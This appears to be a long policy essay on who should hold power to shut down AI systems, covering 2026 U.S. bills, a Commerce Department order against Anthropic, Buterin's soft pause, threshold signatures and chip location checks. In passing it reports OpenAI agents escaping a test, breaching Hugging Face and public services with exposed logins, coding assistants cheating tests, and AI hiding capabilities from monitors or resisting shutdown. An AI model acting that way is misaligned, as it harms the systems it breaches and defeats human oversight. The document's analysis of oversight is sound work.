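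Lempert and colleagues warn that leaders sometimes avoid a hard choice by promising to adapt later. They also point out that a government can correct its mistakes only if its constitution forbids some choices, such as silencing minorities or ignoring election results. A temporary shutdown power should therefore never extend to the AI tools of courts, newspapers or opposition parties merely because an official objects to what they publish. Otherwise, people who oppose renewing the power might be unable to make their case.

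Some measures are much easier to reverse than others. A legislature can repeal a rule that companies must be able to switch off their own servers, and little of the power it created will remain. It can abolish a register of computing centres, but it cannot be sure that nobody kept a copy. A mechanism that stops chips from working unless they receive a regular signal is even harder to undo, because it might remain in millions of machines for as long as people used them. It would also take years to design and install, so governments have strong reasons both to start early and to wait. In the meantime, they could fund research and working prototypes, which would shorten that time without giving anyone control of the chips that people rely on.

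## Who should hold the power to stop AI systems?

The American government has already shut down AI models without a law written for that purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect closed both models to everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an analysis by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who thinks the government has enormous power here but no coherent rules for using it. The department relied on export-control law, although lawyers disagree about whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export. Officials said a trusted partner had got past a model's safeguards in a way that could produce a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the weakness was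 narrow, that regulators already knew about it and that competing models shared it. There was no independent technical standard for deciding who was right.

People who fear rogue AI could see this as a reason to pass a proper law soon, while those who fear overseers could point out that the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February. Several bills in Congress would replace this improvised approach, but they differ on who would hold the power. That choice affects how quickly somebody could stop a rogue system and what a corrupt holder could do.

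### A government department

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the power to stop AI systems to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. As introduced in the U.S. Congress, the bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer such technology to others, through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that only published its models' weights might therefore fall outside the law. A federal agency running its own model would also fall outside it, since it would have no such revenue.

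Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. The Secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident is covered if an AI system does any of the following:

- interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- acts in a way its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or doing at least $100 million of economic damage
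- hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last of these has no minimum level of harm. A coding assistant that cheats to pass a customer's test is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, and such cheating is common enough that a Secretary could probably find a covered incident at any large AI company. Having no minimum helps against a rogue system because the Secretary can act before anyone dies, but it also gives an abusive Secretary a pretext whenever he wants one. His main legal constraint would be that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

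He would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The president appoints all three and can dismiss them, so consultation might catch a technical mistake but would do little to stop an abuse the president wanted.

A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company at the revenue threshold would take in about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the larger penalty would soon ruin it. A company with $20 billion a year in AI revenue would take in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the larger penalty and keep its model running. If it did, the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to take it to court.

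The company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If he didn't answer within five days, his silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no expiration date for an order. If the Secretary shut down a widely used model eight days before an election, he could leave the petition unanswered until the day before the vote, and the order would last through the campaign unless the court acted quickly.

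Under the bill's most dangerous provision, an order issued after an incident could require a company to suspend accounts that the Secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law, or merely the company's terms of service. A Secretary could use a real fault in a model to cut off a newspaper that was investigating him. He would have to argue that the suspension was a proportionate response to the fault, but the newspaper could not use the bill's appeal process to make him do so, because only the company can appeal. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with him might not. Congress could remove the words about terms of service and let suspended users appeal without losing much protection against rogue AI.

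### The attack that the bill might miss

Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggests the bill might not have covered that attack. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began during an internal test. *Broadband Breakfast* also reads the bill as covering only systems a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the model.

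The second gap may be smaller than it looks. The definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of computing. OpenAI sells other models, which would probably make it a covered company, and the Secretary could then argue that his power extends to all its large systems. The wording is ambiguous, so OpenAI could argue the opposite, but the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and covered systems every year, and he could settle the question by rule.

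He would have no such authority over the definition of an incident. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that everything the agents did was part of the test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that agents inside another company's servers had plainly left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and judges might need weeks to decide what it means while the agents were still active.

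There is good reason to exempt tests, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a company that risked a shutdown order whenever they succeeded would have a reason to test less. Congress could avoid discouraging tests and still end the exemption as soon as a system affects anything outside the test environment.

The duty to report might have helped more than the power to shut down. The bill would give a company 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' earlier activity in late May, so if that activity had counted, OpenAI would have had to tell the department by about mid-June, nearly a month before agents reached Hugging Face's servers. It might not have counted, because it took place during training, which is not obviously a kind of testing. Officials might also have missed its significance, as OpenAI's leaders did.

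European law is similarly unclear. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that the EU's AI Act should clarify whether companies must report near misses and incidents involving models they use only internally, according to a summary of their analysis in Dog Shirt Daily's *A Proposed Canada Projection Operation*.

### The developer

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would reportedly leave the kill switch mainly with developers. They usually know which machines a model is running on and have the passwords, so they can act within minutes of discovering a problem. They can also stop part of a service without closing all of it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. The product also blocks the credentials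 the agent needs. A hospital could use such a tool to stop a faulty agent while its other agents kept working.

A developer can act quickly only if it knows about the problem. OpenAI's security staff received the alert that led them to the Hugging Face attack eight days after agents had reached the company's servers. A developer may also hesitate to stop a profitable system, especially if its rivals keep theirs running. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, adds in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer might notice a serious fault in another company's system and need hours or days to reach someone able to stop it. The group therefore wants governments to have switches too, including a way to stop several companies at once.

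Requiring developers by law to have a shutdown switch would give their leaders little new power, since they can already cut off customers. The danger is that they would refuse to use it. A chief executive who had built a secret loyalty to himself into his model would be very unlikely to shut it down, and an emergency button that only his staff could press would not stop him.

The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for people's control over the software they use, objects to giving companies the power to stop AI systems. Its campaigns manager, Greg Farough, was responding to Governor Newsom's order of 18 September, which asked experts to consider requiring emergency shutoffs in California. FOSS Force's *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (2026) reports that Farough accepts the idea of a switch but opposes centralised control of it, "especially by the corporations that provide these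 models". He also doesn't trust an independent organisation to verify the switches. *FOSS Force* takes this to mean that only the person using the software should be able to shut it off. User-only control would protect users from a company or government that wanted to silence them, but the user might be the person directing an attack, and a system that has escaped may have no user.

### A specialised regulator

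The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill would let officials act before an incident and would cover development as well as finished products. But its higher threshold could make them miss early signs. For example, few people could have seen an imminent catastrophic risk when one of OpenAI's agents left a note in May asking others for a missing file.

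Regular assessments would help a regulator recognise such signs by showing it what normal behaviour looks like at each company. But a captured regulator could also use them to learn which company was close to a breakthrough, then find a reason to suspend its work. The June order against Anthropic came from the same department, so creating an under secretary would add expertise without making the regulator independent of the president.

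The plan by Sanders and Casar goes further and would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence. Their summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that is capable enough to dominate humans. Someone would have to judge when a model met this definition, and a captured department could decide that an opponent's model did but that a supporter's, with almost the same abilities, did not. A bipartisan commission whose members serve fixed terms would be a safer judge, though this would achieve little if the president could dismiss them at will.

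Congress must also decide whether states can act as additional overseers. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas of safety. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the bill with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, now wants to keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum. If California could order a shutdown when the federal government refused, a captured federal department would find it harder to protect a dangerous company. But a second government could also issue a wrongful order.

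Suppose, with invented numbers, that two overseers act independently, and each has an 80 per cent chance of acting in time against a rogue system and a 5 per cent chance of issuing a wrongful order in a given year. If either can order a shutdown alone, the chance of a timely shutdown rises to 96 per cent, but the chance of a wrongful one rises to almost 10 per cent. If both must agree, the chance of a timely shutdown falls to 64 per cent and the chance of a wrongful one to 0.25 per cent. Neither arrangement works well if the same person appoints both overseers.

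### Courts

Judges can't watch for rogue systems, and they act only when somebody brings them a case, so they would be a poor defence against AI on their own. But of the possible holders of this power, they have the least scope to abuse it. A corrupt judge could approve a bad order or block a good one, but could not shut down companies on his own initiative.

A law could require a judge's approval before a shutdown or only afterwards. Judges sometimes approve search warrants within hours, so approval beforehand need not take weeks if a judge with technical advisers is always on call. But an AI system might need only minutes to copy itself to new servers. The AI Kill Switch Act relies on review afterwards, by the appeals court that refused in April to suspend the Defense Department's measures against Anthropic. If that court were equally cautious about suspending a shutdown order, a company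 might win its case long after its customers had left.

Congress could instead let the Secretary act at once but have the order expire after 72 hours unless a judge confirmed it. Officials could then stop a dangerous system immediately, but a Secretary who wanted to keep a safe one shut down would have to produce evidence within three days. This arrangement would fail if a faction had also captured the courts.

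### An international body

An American order cannot shut down servers in a country that refuses to cooperate, so ControlAI raises the possibility of an international kill switch. The body controlling it would probably be too slow if it had to wait for several governments to agree, but if it could act quickly everywhere, it would be the most dangerous holder to capture, because its victims would have no country left in which to run their systems. Caplan's warning about a world without free neighbours applies more to such a body than to any other holder.

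An international body might instead receive warnings and ask each government to use its own switch. A government could refuse an abusive request, but one protecting a dangerous AI project could also refuse a justified request. This arrangement would be most useful when governments all wanted to stop the same escaped system and needed to act at the same time. Whether an international body could enforce limits without relying on governments to comply depends partly on hardware and on cryptographic ways of sharing authority.

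### When the holder does nothing

An overseer may fail to act because it lacks staff, cannot decide or wants to help someone, and the law then determines what happens. Under the American AI Security Act, another 2026 bill, a company could deploy its AI if the government missed the review deadline. But under the AI Kill Switch Act, a system would stay shut down if the Secretary did not respond to an appeal.

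A hypothetical example illustrates how much it matters whether AI systems can be deployed when a review is late. Suppose an office has 100 systems to review each year, two of them dangerous. It misses the deadline for 40 of them at random, and catches three-quarters of the dangerous systems it reviews on time. If systems can go ahead when the office is late, an average of 1.1 dangerous systems are deployed each year. If they have to wait, the average falls to 0.3, but about 39 harmless systems are delayed.

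Whether an official's silence lets an AI system proceed or blocks it also affects what a corrupt official can do without leaving a record. If silence lets a system proceed, he can help a friend by losing the file, but to block an enemy he has to issue a refusal, which the company can challenge in court. If silence blocks a system, he can harm an enemy by leaving the application on his desk, and there may be no stated reasons for a judge to examine. People who fear abusive overseers should therefore generally prefer that silence let a system proceed, and people who fear misaligned AI should generally prefer that it block the system.

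They might agree on different rules for different cases. A late review does less lasting damage when a model runs on the company's own servers, because the company can withdraw it. Nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason to make the developer of a very capable open model wait for the review to finish. An office that needed more time could ask for one extension and publish its reasons. If applications could proceed when a review ran late, the office would also need enough staff to keep a company from exploiting the rule by submitting thousands of pages just before the deadline. Reviews before deployment would not stop systems like the one that attacked Hugging Face while its developer was still testing it.

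The AI Kill Switch Act also gives nobody a way to make the Secretary act if he knows that a company has lost control of its AI and chooses not to intervene. A president could protect a favoured company this way, and there would be no order to report to Congress. One solution would be to require the Secretary to explain to Congress in writing whenever he takes no action on an incident report.

### The case against a shutdown law

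Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier's objection to vague kill-switch proposals applies to only part of the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill clearly names one official who would be responsible for acting. It is less clear about whether that official could shut off unreleased models. It is weakest on the question that matters most for preventing abuse, which is when a shutdown would be justified. An unintended goal could mean anything from an assistant that cheats to an attempted takeover. The bill's supporters could reply that a narrower definition might exclude an accident nobody had foreseen. They could keep the broad definition for reporting and small corrections, and require evidence of serious danger before a complete shutdown.

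The British government rejected a kill switch partly because a national power does not reach systems abroad. Hale (2026) makes the same point in the headline of *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, which refers to superintelligences created in the United States. The argument is much weaker in the United States, where a government order would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build many of the most capable systems.

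In September, Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and suggested that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. In Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), supporters of the bill point out that OpenAI's agents have already used exposed logins to get into at least four public services, which would have been a felony if a person had done it. This is good evidence that companies need to be able to stop their systems, but weaker evidence that the government should be able to order them to, because OpenAI tried to contain its agents without an order once it understood what they were doing. The administration's case against shutdown powers is also weaker because it had shut down two of Anthropic's models three months earlier.

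Other critics fear that a kill switch would itself cause a disaster. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that mandatory switches would endanger critical infrastructure, and compares the plan to a 1990s American one for encryption chips whose keys the government could obtain. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes a similar view. The comparison with the Clipper Chip is only partly fair. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would send an order to the company and its employees would carry it out, so breaking into the department would not give a hacker direct control of the switch. But someone who hacked the company could misuse its shutdown system, and even a lawful order could do great harm if hospitals and power companies relied on one model. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider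 that risk when writing the rules, and must consider letting customers switch to a backup or an earlier version. Requiring a tested backup for essential services would be safer.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

While Congress debated these bills, Trump made arrangements that depend mostly on him. On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, 2026).

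An unenforceable accord leaves the president to decide who oversees it, whether a company has broken it and how to respond. He can't use it to compel a shutdown, but a company that wants government contracts or export licences has reasons to do what he asks. Nobody can use the accord to make him act against a dangerous system at a friendly company, and it gives an unfriendly company no right of appeal if he puts pressure on it. The accord therefore does little about the risk of misaligned AI or of abusive overseers, except as far as the companies choose to keep their promises.

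Clayton's appointment would also weaken a safeguard in the AI Kill Switch Act. The Director of National Intelligence is one of the two officials the Secretary must consult before ordering a shutdown. If the Director also ran the president's AI force, the Secretary would be consulting someone already responsible for carrying out the president's policy.

### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump will still be president. Lieu, who has just won the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, wants Congress to pass his bill before the new members arrive. If it does, the power to stop AI systems will go first to a Secretary who answers to Trump. Whoever becomes president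 in January 2029 will inherit that power, with the same broad definition of an incident and the same weak appeal. Both parties therefore have reason to consider how an opponent's appointee would use it, including Republicans who trust the present Secretary and Democrats who expect to win in 2028 but may lose in 2032.

The elections also changed who would receive the Secretary's reports. When Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, the president's party controlled Congress and had little reason to embarrass him. The new majority will have more reason to ask questions, but may not get answers. *The “Alfred Hitchcock’s The Bird Dogs” Edition*, an episode of the national security podcast Rational Security, describes the White House's preparations to resist. The White House counsel warned incoming committee chairs that their plans could "cross the line into blatant criminality", and told agencies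 to get White House approval before any official agreed to testify. A report to Congress is a weak check if nobody can question its author. Publishing each order, with technical secrets removed, would let journalists and the affected users examine it without the White House's permission.

None of the shutdown bills seems close to becoming law. On 26 November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan has since begun rewriting the bill, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January, including those from Kennedy, Sanders and Casar, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce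 them. That would give the sponsors a chance to add an expiry date for shutdown orders and a right of appeal for users before any Secretary has the power to issue such orders.

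## Can hardware and cryptography keep an overseer within limits?

An expiry date or a right of appeal restrains a Secretary only while officials obey the courts. Some engineers would rather build limits into the chips, so that an improper order would fail even if a faction controlled the judges. For example, a chip might need approval from three separate bodies to keep running, or might prove that it was in a permitted country without revealing which building. Such designs can restrain an overseer who works through the chips, but not one who sends the police to cut off a data centre's electricity.

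### Buterin's soft pause

Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Governments would use this "soft pause" if AI close to superintelligence began to act in ways that risked catastrophe. He thinks people working with wartime urgency could achieve as much in a year as they would in a hundred years of complacency. Nobody can check that ratio, but the plan would be useful even if a year of urgent work were worth only five years of complacency.

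Every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that controls whether it can run. The component would look for digital signatures. A digital signature is a number attached to a message, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but which anyone can check. The system would work like this:

1. Each week, three major international bodies sign a message such as "AI chips may run in week 37".
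2. Data centres download the three signatures and pass them to their chips.
3. Each chip checks all three and runs until the end of the week.
4. If any signature is missing the following week, the chip stops.

Buterin doesn't name the bodies, but at least one must have no military ties.

The message does not identify any particular device, so the same signatures work in every data centre. An overseer who wanted to shut down a newspaper's AI tools this way would have to shut down the government's too. Buterin contrasts this with shutdowns that rely on legal force, which he expects would end up exempting armies.

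The three bodies could still cheat by signing in secret and giving the signatures only to a favoured project. An optional part of Buterin's design would make this harder by also requiring chips to check for proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers hold and nobody can secretly alter. Anyone could then copy the signatures and use them.

The scheme would leave out laptops and other consumer devices, which is partly why Buterin aims to cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent and not 100. He expects strong pressure against including them because going online each week would be a nuisance. He argues that a cut of that size could decide whether people win or lose a fast struggle with a runaway AI.

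The soft pause might come too late for the fastest struggles. Chips that already had the week's signatures would keep running for up to seven days after the bodies decided to stop, or three and a half days on average. Nitzberg's version, with a message every minute, would be much quicker. The soft pause would stop hospitals' AI along with everything else, so governments would hesitate to use it against a fault at one company. It suits an emergency that develops over months better than an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where OpenAI needed to stop one group of agents quickly.

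Political agreement may be harder to get than the technology. According to Coinlive, a critic called the plan naive because nobody would enforce it with military force. Buterin agreed that it was a daunting task and replied that almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult.

### Sharing a key among several holders

A threshold signature lets any k of n key holders authorise an action together. Suppose any two of three officials should be able to recover the secret number 7. They use a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. Each official gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two officials can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One official cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require three officials, they could use a curve that takes three points to determine.

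In a threshold signature scheme, each holder signs with a share of a secret signing key, and any k of these partial signatures combine into one valid signature, so nobody has to assemble the whole key. In many such schemes, the finished signature doesn't reveal who signed. Separate signatures, as in Buterin's design, would let the public see which holders had approved an order.

The choice of k affects both risks. Suppose five holders share the power to order a shutdown. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three captured holders can issue an abusive order, and three obstructive ones can block a justified order. The table compares three rules using invented probabilities, with each holder independently having a 10 per cent chance of being captured and a 20 per cent chance of obstructing a justified order or failing to respond in time.

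| Rule for ordering a shutdown | Captured holders needed for abuse | Obstructive holders needed to block | Chance that enough are captured | Chance that a justified order fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 67% |

If an order needs signatures from k of n holders, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing to sign. With five holders, the numbers needed to authorise and to block add up to six, so requiring one more signature means that abuse takes one more holder and obstruction takes one fewer.

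Adding holders can reduce both risks. Under a 4-of-7 rule with the same assumptions, the chance that enough holders are captured to allow abuse falls to 0.3 per cent, and the chance that a justified order fails falls to 3.3 per cent. But seven independent holders are harder to find than five, and independence matters more than the exact rule. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that one government captures all five original holders at once. The chance of abuse then rises from 0.9 to 5.8 per cent under the 3-of-5 rule, and it is at least 5 per cent even if all five must sign.

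### Power to stop and power to continue

In Buterin's design, chips can continue running only if all three bodies sign, so any one of them could cause a shutdown by not signing. Requiring all three signatures therefore does not protect against a hasty shutdown.

With five holders, a 5-of-5 rule for continued operation would let any one holder stop the chips. A 2-of-5 rule would require four refusals to stop them, but any two holders could keep a dangerous system running. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three holders could stop the chips or keep them running.

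Buterin's rule therefore favours people who fear rogue AI. Someone who took control of one of the bodies could threaten to halt the world's data centres until governments met a demand. A halt would also stop the blackmailer's own chips, which would discourage some of these threats, but a state with little advanced AI would have less to lose.

Accidents such as a flood or a broken machine could also cause a shutdown. If each body had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of at least one worldwide shutdown in a year would be about 14 per cent. If any two of the three signatures were enough, the chance would fall below 0.02 per cent, but no single body could then stop a dangerous system.

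Designers could also set different rules for brief and long shutdowns. Chips might stop for 72 hours if two of five key holders signed an order, then restart unless four signed an extension. This would allow a quick response to rogue AI while guarding against abusive overseers with a time limit that a court under their control could not remove.

### Proving a fact without revealing the data

Dividing the keys does not limit what an overseer learns about people. Zero-knowledge proofs can help, because they let someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

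Suppose Alice has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that they differ. Bob hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Alice tells him whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Bob can be confident that the balls differ, though he still doesn't know which one is red.

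A company could use a similar method to show that it had obeyed a computing limit. Suppose its three data centres performed 4 × 10²³, 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²³ operations in a training run. It could prove that the total was below the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ without disclosing the three figures or the model it trained. If a proof replaced the draft's inspection of code and data, a corrupt inspector would have less to steal or pass to a rival.

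The proof shows only that the total follows from the figures supplied. The overseer also needs reliable figures, perhaps from chips that sign records of their own work, and some way to find data centres that the company left out. If a company can't produce a valid proof, inspectors may have to look at the underlying data. The overseer would then have detailed access only to companies under suspicion. Proofs about a large AI workload may require a lot of extra computing, so a company would probably prove facts about summaries of a training run rather than about every step.

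### Chips that check rules

*Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group that opposes encryption backdoors, describes two designs that go beyond weekly signatures. RAND proposed both in January 2024. One gives a chip a licence for a set amount of processing, and the chip's owner must renew the licence. The other limits which chips, or how many, a chip can communicate with, which would make it harder to assemble a large cluster without permission.

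*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more adaptable system. It is the first of three parts commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. A "guarantee processor" would check how people use an AI chip, and a secure enclosure would protect the hardware from tampering. Depending on its rules, the processor might count the operations in a training run or check that a developer has completed a required test.

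The second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), covers the engineering. It compares building the system into new chips with adding it to existing ones, and also considers changing only software or firmware, the basic code that operates a device. One option uses the component that connects a computer to its network, and another uses encryption when forming a cluster of chips. The first part recommends this study to potential funders and developers, which suggests that much of the technology still had to be built in April 2025. The third part covers governance uses, such as treaties on AI development.

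A permanent limit of 10²⁴ operations would become too loose as algorithms improved, so somebody must be able to change the chips' rules. But if one department could load any rule it liked, it could let its allies train larger models than everyone else, or stop a critic's chips altogether.

A threshold rule could govern updates as well as shutdowns. For example, chips might accept a new rule only if four of five holders had signed it, it had been public for 30 days, and it applied equally to every owner. The waiting period would give people time to object but would be dangerous in an emergency, so designers could allow immediate changes that expire after a few days. They would also have to restrict the power to alter the update procedure, or a captured holder could remove all these protections in one step.

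### The location checks in the Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring something much simpler. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop companies from smuggling American AI chips to China and other restricted countries. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced versions of it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

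The bill's best-known method measures a signal's travel time. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains that a "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the trip there and back takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because the chip might be in the right place but have a poor connection.

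In June, Huizenga (2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*) proposed adding the measure to the annual defence bill. The Commerce Secretary would have a year to require a reliable way to verify whether exported data-centre chips had gone to a restricted country. Options include signals, audits at the buyer's site, and regular declarations from an American company that keeps control of the chips.

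The requirement needs only a yes-or-no answer about whether someone has diverted a chip, which a zero-knowledge proof could in principle give without revealing the chip's exact location. But the amendment would also let the Secretary keep a record of where every exported chip is and who is using it, which could be abused in the same ways as any other compute register. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes making the record compulsory because it could help to verify a future AI treaty.

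The amendment treats users unequally in two ways. The Secretary could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, and the rules would not apply to chips inside the United States. Buterin objects to this approach in export controls generally, because it rests on the assumption that only the other side needs restraint. The American exemption is also a large gap for someone worried about misaligned AI, since an escaped system could be running on the exempt chips.

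Under another clause, nothing in the measure directs the Secretary to require a kill switch or a mechanism that stops chips from working outside a permitted area. This is weaker than a ban, because the Secretary could later require "enhanced" mechanisms and might argue that a remote shutdown feature counts as one. Chip makers could answer that Congress plainly meant to keep such features out. Congress could remove the doubt by forbidding the Secretary to require them.

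Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also points out that the version passed in March allows "periodic" inspections. Inspectors will learn much less from a visit the data centre's owner expects than from a surprise one. The 2025 bill had set a deadline of 180 days for basic mechanisms, and Rehman calculates that better ones might not become compulsory until about four years after the law passes.

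### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia designs most of the chips in this dispute. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its graphics processing units (GPUs) "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Hospitals use these GPUs in MRI scanners and airports use them in radar systems, so a remote shutdown could endanger people who have nothing to do with advanced AI. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes his warning that such features would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

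This is a strong argument against one key that can disable every chip. It is weaker against Buterin's plan, which divides the power to disable chips and leaves out consumer hardware, though a hospital that relied on a data centre would still lose its service if the centre's chips were disabled. It hardly applies to a location check, which cannot stop a chip. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to resist, because foreign customers may avoid chips that send information to the US government. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned the company about whether location features could act as backdoors.

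The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that even location checks could create new weaknesses. American and allied governments use the same chips, and a flaw could expose where their machines are or let someone disable them. It also warned that a correct location may not reveal who is using a chip. A server in Singapore might belong to Google or to a shell company training a model for someone in China. Its concern about the cost of extra components applies less to the June amendment, which doesn't direct the Secretary to require physical hardware changes for location checks.

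Nvidia has since moved closer to what Congress wants. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips and can estimate the chips' location from signal delays. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act as untested and potentially unworkable. But according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could comply. Foster acknowledges that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

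On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence so that the Commerce Department could audit the location and identity of their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse to comply.

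Fleet Intelligence is consistent with Reber's statement, because customers know about it and Nvidia has not presented it as a way to disable chips. But some foreign customers must now accept monitoring to get Nvidia's best products. Nvidia has become a kind of overseer itself, with a growing record of other firms' computing.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* quotes unnamed sources as saying that Senator Tim Scott, the last person whose approval the bill needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence package. The sources also said the bill had changed little. Congress has passed the defence package every year for half a century.

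Foster plans to go further next year. He wants to require a licence to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. If officials could cancel licences one at a time, they could switch off a single company's chips, which Buterin's shared signatures are designed to prevent. That power would help officials stop a dangerous system, but a government could also use it to punish a company.

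| Design | What an overseer could learn | What an overseer could stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Where exported chips are, and perhaps who uses them | Nothing directly | Nvidia's software in use; law awaiting final votes |
| Foster's licences | Which chips have a valid licence | Possibly one owner's chips | Bill planned for 2027 |
| Buterin's soft pause | Nothing about individual users | All participating chips together | Proposal |
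| Flexible guarantees | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules | Design published in 2025 |

### Factories, stolen keys and uncovered chips

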